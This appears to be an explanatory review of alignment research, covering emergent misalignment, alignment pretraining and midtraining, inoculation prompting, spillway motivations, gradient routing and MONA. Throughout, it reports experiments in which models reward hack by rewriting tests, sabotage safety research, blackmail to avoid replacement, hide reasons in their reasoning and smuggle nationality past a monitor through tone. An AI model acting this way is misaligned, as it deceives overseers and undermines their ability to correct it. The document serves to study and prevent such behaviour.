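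Even harmless training data can make a model misaligned. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became somewhat misaligned. Answers that expressed popular tastes did not have this effect.

Reinforcement learning can do the same if it rewards cheating. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about reward hacks, then trained it on coding tasks whose graders it could fool. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model learned to exploit the reward and, at about the same point in training, started trying to sabotage safety research. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a replication where misalignment appeared inconsistently. Models that were strongly penalised for moving away from the starting model were less misaligned, but their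 written reasoning more often hid the real reason for an action. The researchers suspect that these models had simply memorised the hack. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the bad behaviour spread only to tasks similar to those in training. Learning to cheat evidently doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned, and whether it does may depend partly on what the model has read about cheating beforehand.

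### The character behind the data

The leading explanation is Anthropic's persona selection model. A pretrained model has learned to imitate many characters because predicting text requires it. Later training makes it usually act as one of them, the helpful assistant. Training on new examples then strengthens whatever character would be likely to produce them. An assistant that slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious or careless in other ways too, so a model trained on examples of this comes to act like such a character in general.

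If the model updated by Bayes' rule, this could take only a few examples. Suppose the chance that the assistant is a malicious character starts at 1 in 1,000. The malicious character puts a flaw into half of its programs, while a well-meaning one does so by mistake in 5%. The malicious character is therefore ten times as likely to write a flawed program, so each one multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by ten. After three such programs, the two characters are about equally likely. But if the user has asked for flawed code to teach a security class, both characters would supply it, and the odds would not change. Fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule only loosely, but Tan and colleagues note that, as the calculation predicts, flawed code causes much less misalignment when the training conversations give an educational reason for it.

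Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work in which researchers found directions in a model's activations that correspond to toxic characters. Pushing the activations along these directions made the model misbehave across many tasks. In related work, fine-tuning on bad advice suppressed features associated with helpful, explanatory answers, and reactivating those features made the model behave well again.

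In a fictional scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Kutasov and colleagues think the model sometimes treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about fictional AIs in pretraining.

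The odd tastes in music are harder to explain this way because they aren't malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still infers ill intent from the answers. That may be right, but it is difficult to refute, because one could attribute a bad character to almost any unusual data.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

If models draw on characters from pretraining, developers could supply better characters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For two of the models, about 1% of the text was invented articles, stories and textbook chapters about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in the documents given to one model and badly in those given to the other. They trained the third model on ordinary web text and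 the fourth on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
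| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The added documents often show an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such decisions. After identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

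Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning. The final model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) nevertheless argues for starting at the first token, because pretraining covers many more contexts than later training and early values may last longer. Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and it did not protect the models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

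Documents can also influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used *midtraining*, a stage of training on documents between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. One copy of a small model was trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a belief in affordable goods, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by an attachment to American culture. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper things in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

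In a more serious test, Li and colleagues put a model in charge of a fictional company's email, where it discovered that it might be replaced and could prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking secrets. Training on documents about how a model should regard its own replacement, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, fine-tuning that included written reasoning left rates of 48% and 14%. When the documents gave only rules, one model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. This fell to 12% when the documents gave more detailed rules, and to 2% when they explained the values behind the original rules.

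Kutasov and colleagues also found that including reasons in the training data helps. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in their tests only reduced misaligned actions from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also discussed its values reduced them to about 3%. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advised users about ethical dilemmas did at least as well, although the AI never faced a dilemma of its own in them. In separate experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%.

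### What later training does to the effect

The head start a model gets from training on documents is valuable only if it lasts through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that it did, at least when they trained a smaller Claude model on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. Anthropic has similarly found that training on documents about reward hacking can increase or decrease a model's reward hacking, and that the effect often lasts through later training.

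OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less favourable test. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on their documents about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. The expected differences remained on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice scenarios, but were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic conversations, the copies trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as the third, and the two kinds had mostly similar effects. On agentic tasks, average scores did not differ significantly. Perhaps training on any documents about alignment makes the subject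 more salient to the model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the point where the effect fails. In their invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The researchers trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 decisions in which the same crew satisfied the charter and maximised profit. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

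The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 training decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following in the first group fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second fell from 92% to 46%. In conversation, though, the charter models still recalled and endorsed the charter about as well as before.

Bayes' rule suggests that such a reversal is unsurprising. Suppose a profit-seeker picks the cheaper crew in 90% of conflicts and a charter-follower in 10%. Each profitable decision then multiplies the odds of profit-seeking by nine, and 164 of them multiply the odds by about 10¹⁵⁶. No realistic initial advantage for charter-following would outweigh that. Documents can affect which motive a model learns when several fit the training data equally well, but a few examples that favor one motive may be enough to break the tie.

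Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even when both motives earned the same reward. In models that answered without written reasoning, reading about the charter increased charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but only 8% after reinforcement learning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew.

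Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but never affected a decision in fine-tuning. The documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the documents described the rules without showing anyone apply them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to instil behaviour that is too rare or dangerous to demonstrate. Still, the researchers relied on published methods and mostly ran each experiment once, so a leading developer may do better.

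Anthropic's and OpenAI's results may disagree because their reinforcement learning rewarded different things. Anthropic's tasks rewarded the harmless behaviour its documents described, while OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers and gave the model little reward for keeping the described character. The companies also used different documents, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

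*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions in the training data but not the answers. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction asking for the trait that the model should not learn, then removes it when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics problems, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picks up both habits. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to use capitals but answered in English once the instruction was removed. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, the model trained without the instruction answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the instruction to the Spanish half reduced this to practically zero.

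The same technique also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data containing flawed code, reward hacks or odd tastes. The models still learned these narrow behaviours but showed little misalignment beyond them. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned code but no flaws did not limit misalignment in this way, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

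Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so the model needs to change less to produce them. In terms of the earlier calculation, a well-meaning assistant would also write flawed code if told to, so the flawed code is no longer evidence of a bad character.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four additional supervised settings in a separate paper from the same month, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. One of their instructions to the model was to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. They present the method as a way to cope with imperfect oversight, since better oversight can be expensive or impossible.

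Inoculation has several costs:

- **The developer must know what to ask for.** A broad description can be enough, however. Tan and colleagues blocked a hidden trigger for bad behaviour with an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token".
- **Wanted traits can weaken.** In GPT-4.1, the instruction about Spanish also made the model use capitals less often.
- **The unwanted trait can come back.** Inoculated models still misbehaved under some other instructions, including one about the security of their code.

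*conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven setups and finds that some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompting arises because a model can tie everything it learns, good and bad, to the exact wording of the training instruction. All of it then fades when the wording changes. Rephrasing the instruction during training restored the good trait when the model was later used, but also brought back more of the bad one.

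Suppressing a behaviour doesn't always produce the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that agree with users' false claims about mathematics. A good answer has to reject the claim and give the correct result, which inoculated models rarely did.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because the model has to produce the behaviour itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model its hacks were acceptable reduced emergent misalignment. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* points out that some misalignment remained and that the model still hacked when deployed. Redwood suggests the protection might wear off because paying attention to the instruction takes some computation. If hacking always earns reward, training may favour a model that ignores the instruction and hacks everywhere.

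In *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"*, researchers trained the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning on programming problems. Each problem had one wrong test case, so an honest solution could never earn the reward, but copying the expected answers could. When the model was trained with the best instruction that asked for hacking in general terms, it still hacked about half the time after the researchers removed the instruction. When it was trained with an instruction that described the exact hack, it hacked close to 0% of the time. The specific instruction is less useful in practice, because a developer who already knows the hack could often detect and penalise it.

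Inoculation prompting seems compatible with training on better documents. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* applied it to two models that had undergone alignment pretraining and one that had not, and found no measurable interference between the two methods.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

If bad behaviour in one area can spread to others, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that put these traits under pressure in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a manager wants a quick software update on 620 warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter for a visitor. Each conversation had its own marking criteria, which in this case favoured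 the least risky plan that would work.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and OpenAI's usual mix made up the rest. A comparison model was trained on the usual mix alone, with the same amount of compute. On new conversations of the same kind, the average trait score was 0.607 for the model trained on the conversations and 0.406 for the comparison model.

The researchers also ran 53 other evaluations, on topics including deception, reward hacking, scheming and medical advice. The trained model did better on 44 of them, or 83%, and its average advantage over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the large number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The model did no worse on the capability tests and better on some, including a software engineering test on which it gained 7.1 points.

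A version trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, where passing the tests requires cheating, its score for avoiding the cheat rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In another run, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the multi-area conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The benefit therefore came from the reward rather than from practice on difficult conversations alone.

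The trained model was also harder to corrupt. When the models were told to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both responded about equally well to an instruction to be a careful adviser. The fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered the trained model's score on general alignment questions by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The smaller drop might therefore come from reinforcement learning in general.

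The trained model also refused more often than the comparison model, declining 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2%, and 2.7% of requests in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. It still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where both models answered, so the gains did not come from refusing. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that if reinforcement learning can entrench a good character, it could also entrench a bad one.

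### A harmless motive for reward hacking

Training on good traits doesn't fix faulty graders elsewhere in the training mix, so a model may still learn that cheating earns reward. That reward is the same whether the model cheats because the instructions seem to allow it, because it wants a high score, or because it is hostile to its users. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen motives that the model acts on during training. *Exploration shaping* therefore aims to influence which motives a model tries out, so that an acceptable one is already common when the first rewards arrive. Tice and colleagues similarly suggest that starting close to the intended values may make a model less likely to pick up a wrong goal early in training and then protect it by pretending to be aligned.

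Even if exploration shaping gives a better motive a head start, training can still come to favor a worse motive that earns slightly more reward. Exploration shaping is therefore most promising where several motives lead to the same hack.

Redwood's *spillway* proposal, named after the channel that safely releases excess water from a dam, applies this idea to reward hacking. The developer would give the model a simple, easily satisfied desire to score well on the current task. Reward hacking would then strengthen that desire instead of something more dangerous, such as a long-term wish for power. Once the model is in use, the developer would tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, which should leave it free to act on its other motives. This works only if the model believes the developer and still has good motives.

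The proposal differs from inoculation in when it acts. Inoculation changes the instructions during reinforcement learning, while a spillway changes the model's motives beforehand, through documents and examples. Developers could combine the two. Redwood Research sees several ways a spillway could backfire:

- The desire for a high score might crowd out the good motives.
- Talking about scores could make the model hack sooner and more often.
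- Abilities learned in pursuit of a score might be less available once the model has no reason to pursue one.
- Some hacks may become reflexes, which no promise about scores would stop.

The first test used the same flawed programming problems as the inoculation experiment above. The researchers trained Llama on documents about PRISM-4, an imaginary AI with a spillway motive, and then on 200 examples in which PRISM-4 has no guaranteed score and decides to hack. After reinforcement learning, they told the model that its score was guaranteed, and it hacked about 10% of the time. It hacked far less often than with the general inoculation instruction, but more often than with the specific one. Without the 200 examples, it hacked almost every time.

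The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the inoculated models had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The 200 examples also used the same hack the model would later need, which a developer usually won't know in advance. Because every problem was flawed, the training taught the model nothing useful. A good next test would mix sound problems with flawed ones and use different hacks in the examples.

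Exploration shaping may partly explain the result. Before reinforcement learning began, the prepared model already hacked about 40% of the time without a guaranteed score and almost never with one. The model therefore had less hacking left to learn during training, and less of it may have carried over to cases with a guaranteed score. The specific inoculation instruction also made hacking common from the start. But a few of the 95 runs did not fit this pattern, and the researchers do not think exploration shaping fully explains the result.

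### Better behaviour or better knowledge of the test

A common objection to all these results is that a model may only have learned what alignment tests reward. The simplest version is that the test itself was in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Tice and colleagues held back some scenarios when they generated their documents, and the effect was just as strong on those. However, the models in the Tice study only had to choose between two described actions, and a model can identify the action an examiner prefers without being disposed to take it.

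Some of the evidence supports the objection. Training on scenarios close to Anthropic's tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations very different from the tests, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with more general methods. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, the difference between the effects of good and bad documents persisted on multiple-choice questions but disappeared when the model had to act. Baines and colleagues' dispatchers kept endorsing a charter they had mostly stopped following.

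The results on beneficial traits hold up better. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used privacy-protected material from real use of OpenAI's products, so the prompts should look less like a test. The trained model did better on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, well below the overall average of 9.1. Recognising tests might account for part of the difference, or the comparison model may have had less room to improve on ordinary conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that awareness of being tested could still contribute.

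Realistic prompts can't rule out that the model learned that graders like honesty and caution, and now tries to please an imagined grader everywhere. Such a model would do well on real conversations too, but its good behaviour would depend on what it believed about graders, as the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour did. Researchers could test this with the method of Højmark and colleagues, by giving two copies of the trait-trained model opposite beliefs about whether graders reward honesty. If both copies stayed equally honest, their honesty would probably not depend on pleasing a grader.

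## Confining functions and planning horizons by design

Training data and instructions can make a good motive more likely, but they don't control which part of the network learns it or how far ahead the model plans for reward. Developers can influence both more directly without changing the model's main task. They can choose which weights each training example changes, force most weights to zero so that the rest are easier to interpret, or stop later rewards from strengthening earlier actions.

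### Choosing which weights learn from an example

*Gradient routing* lets each training example change only certain weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. In its simplest form, the usual gradient step becomes

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*(*m*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*L*)

Here *θ* is the list of weights, *η* is the step size, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss on example *x*. The mask *m*(*x*) holds one number for each weight, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. A weight changes as usual if its mask is 1 and stays the same if its mask is 0. The whole network can still help compute the answer.

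Suppose a network has two blocks of weights, A and B, and learns two kinds of facts, ordinary and hazardous. Each block has one weight for each kind. The network's output for a fact is the sum of the two blocks' weights for that kind. The right output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. All the weights start at 0.

Ordinary training gives both blocks the same gradient, so every weight rises to 0.5. With routing, ordinary facts update only block A and hazardous facts update only block B, so one weight in each block rises to 1 and the other stays at 0.

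| Network | Output for ordinary facts | Output for hazardous facts |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind of training, both blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary training, B deleted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routing, B deleted | 1 | 0 |

A developer with perfect labels could get the same result by filtering the hazardous facts out of the training data. Routing has an advantage when the labels are incomplete. If the developer recognises only half of the hazardous examples and lets the rest update both blocks, block B learns from every hazardous example and A from half of them, so B's weight rises twice as fast. The weights stop rising when they add up to 1, at 2/3 for B and 1/3 for A, so deleting B leaves an output of 1/3. With filtering, the network would still learn from the missed examples, and given enough of them its output would reach 1.

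Routing does better here because B has already learned part of the answer, which leaves a smaller error for A to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption* and found signs of it in a language model with 303 million parameters. They routed the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations, and words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same number.

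In a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to a small group of units. Deleting those units at first damaged the whole model, raising the loss even more on ordinary text than on virology text. The researchers repaired most of the damage with 32 steps of training on ordinary text. They then retrained the model on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge came back. The loss was still up by 0.182 on virology text, compared with 0.032 on ordinary text. Leaving the routed words out of the measurement hardly changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than those words.

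Cloud and colleagues also confined part of an agent's behaviour. They wanted an agent on a five-by-five grid to reach diamonds and not ghosts, but they could check which it had reached only on some squares, and the agent could see which squares those were. An agent trained on reward alone learned to avoid ghosts on checked squares and seek nearby ghosts on unchecked ones. With routing, reaching a diamond on a checked square updated one module, and reaching a ghost on a checked square updated another. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module. With 5% of squares checked, this agent did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much checking.

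### Removing knowledge from language models

A later version of the method, *selective gradient masking*, also prepares the network for the deletion. Training on text labelled hazardous updates only the removable weights. Text labelled safe passes through the network with those weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Training on unlabelled text updates all the weights.

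Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used it to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model they had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Dividing the second number of tokens by the first gives the *leakage*, about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the labels missed up to 40% of the Spanish, and smaller models leaked more.

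Shilov and colleagues tested how easily a model relearns a subject it has lost. They used gradient masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on biology until it matched a model that had never lost the subject. This took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for a model whose training data had left out biology and related subjects. When a standard unlearning method was applied after training instead, relearning took only 13 million tokens. Gradient masking also slowed the learning of everything else, by as much as losing about 5% or 6% of the computing power would.

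Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model with 800 million parameters four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch on any combination, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. They measured a model's knowledge of a subject as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. When they labelled only half of the data, this fraction was 0.60 for subjects removed with modules and 0.85 for subjects removed by filtering. With complete labels, the modular models closely matched filtered ones at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that normally follow pretraining.

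These methods work only if the developer uses them from the start of pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead moved knowledge within finished *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from those the router chose unusually often for hazardous text. During further training, hazardous text updated only the new experts and ordinary text only the old ones, while the router learned from both.

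In Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, deleting the new experts cut accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. But some of the hazardous knowledge remained outside the new experts. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Jin and colleagues then reduced it to 29.6% by applying a conventional unlearning step to the remaining weights.

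They also measured how much knowledge returned after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. The score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% in Qwen3.5 and from 29.6% to 55.0% in Intern-S2. With the best conventional method, Qwen3.5's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before this fine-tuning, so that the experts could absorb the updates, and deleted them again afterwards. An outsider who downloaded the public model would not have those experts, so the comparison doesn't show how hard it would be to restore the knowledge in that model.

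### Confining reward hacking

Developers can penalise reward hacks that a monitor catches, but the model may then learn hacks that the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a monitor only to decide which weights to update. They attached two adapters, one of them removable, to a language model. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the removable adapter, and all other attempts updated both. The monitor's flags did not affect the reward, so the model gained nothing by hiding a hack from the monitor.

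They tested this on Qwen3-8B, using arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return both a solution and the code that tests it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule against reusing a number, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor could detect only replaced tests. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped replacing tests but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. With routing, it replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts, but it hardly cheated after the researchers deleted the removable adapter. Its solve rate on a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than before this training. When the researchers skipped the routing, trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

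This success doesn't necessarily show absorption. The model never took up the undetectable cheats, probably because replacing the test already earned full reward. In some smaller experiments, models did keep using hacks the monitor missed, and routing still reduced hacking. Absorption could explain this, but so could an effect like inoculation prompting. If the removable adapter already makes a hack likely, learning from that hack changes the other adapter less. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for both explanations limited.

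They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on coding transcripts. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to hack, this model hacked on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts hacked on about 30%. Without that prompt, the hacking rate was below about 5% for most methods, so the test could not clearly distinguish them.

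The method often reduces performance on the intended task. Useful skills can end up in the removable adapter, and if every sampled attempt is a hack, training has no legitimate attempts to reinforce. To limit this loss, the researchers switched off the removable adapter for part of training. Without this step, performance on two of six toy tasks fell to nearly zero. They also had to modify the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. That division would have cancelled the intended differences in how strongly the two adapters learned.

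### Whether a confined function can return

Deleting a block removes only what that block holds. The Intern-S2 result shows that much of a function can remain in other weights, especially when the model learned it before the developer tried to confine it. Even a network that has lost knowledge can relearn it, as the biology experiment showed. Users can also supply the missing information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this.

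Reinforcement learning can also restore a hack after the adapter is deleted. If training continues and the hack still earns extra reward, the remaining weights can learn it as soon as the model samples it again. Ward and colleagues avoided this by deleting the adapter at the end of training. A developer who keeps retraining an agent would have to keep the removable adapter in place each time, much as Jin and colleagues did with their experts.

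Roland and colleagues point out that some functions may be impossible to separate cleanly because they overlap with abilities the developer wants. This is probably a bigger problem for motives than for specialised knowledge. Working out what a grader will reward takes many of the same skills as working out what a user wants, so deleting one ability could damage the other.

### Networks with few connections

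Gradient routing requires developers to name a function in advance and label at least some examples of it. Another approach is to make whatever the network learns easier to find. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, keeping fewer as training went on. The sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000. Each unit has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

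The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or group of connected units, that could perform it while all other units stayed fixed at their average values. At the same level of accuracy, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Disabling only the units in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which shows that the model depended on them.

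The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then copies that information to the end of the text. Another circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

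A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A use that takes less computing power may be to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between their activations. In an early test, changing the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark also changed which mark the ordinary model was likely to write. These tasks are far simpler than anything that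 would reveal an agent's goals.

### Cutting off credit for later reward

Reinforcement learning normally strengthens an action for later rewards as well as immediate ones. An agent can therefore learn to set up a reward hack several steps in advance, even if no single step looks wrong. *Myopic optimisation* prevents this by ignoring later rewards, but on its own it would also stop the agent from learning useful preparatory steps.

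Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined it with advice from an overseer who does look ahead. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At step *i*, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and the *discount factor* *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts. MONA replaces this with

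*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the overseer's approval, a prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn plans with many steps, but only where the overseer can see the point of each one.

Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program that must pass them. The overseer gives 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.6 for very easy ones, without realising that easy tests make cheating possible. The program earns 0.5 on average against thorough tests and 1 against easy ones. The table shows how each method scores the choice of tests when *γ* is 1 and the overseer's approval is the only reward at the first step.

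| Tests | Approval | Later reward | Ordinary score | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Very easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

If the agent starts by writing easy and thorough tests equally often, its average score is 1.45 under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.7 under MONA. The policy gradient for easy tests is then 0.5 × (1.6 − 1.45) = 0.075 under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.05 under MONA. The agent therefore learns to write easy tests under ordinary training and thorough ones under MONA, although both use the same rewards.

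The overseer has to give approval before seeing the outcome. If the overseer waited to see how the program scored and added the result to the approval, easy tests would again get 1.6 and thorough tests 1.3. If the overseer liked both kinds of tests equally, MONA would not train the agent to prefer either, so the agent's choice would depend on its earlier habits.

### What MONA prevented, and what it costs

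Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but overly simple tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Under MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. In the data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions. But the hidden signals returned when the approval was based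 on decisions that a frozen model made from the summaries.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and earn the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the results the original researchers had released for neural-network agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA ended with no hacking and with the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

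Those agents had a perfect overseer, but Heath also tried approval from classifiers trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so the agents may have needed more training. Still, an agent that does very little will rarely hack anyway, so this result is weak evidence about how safe learned approval would be.

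Even with a good overseer, MONA excludes strategies that the overseer can't foresee. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because an incomprehensible strategy could just as well be harmful. In January 2025, they thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

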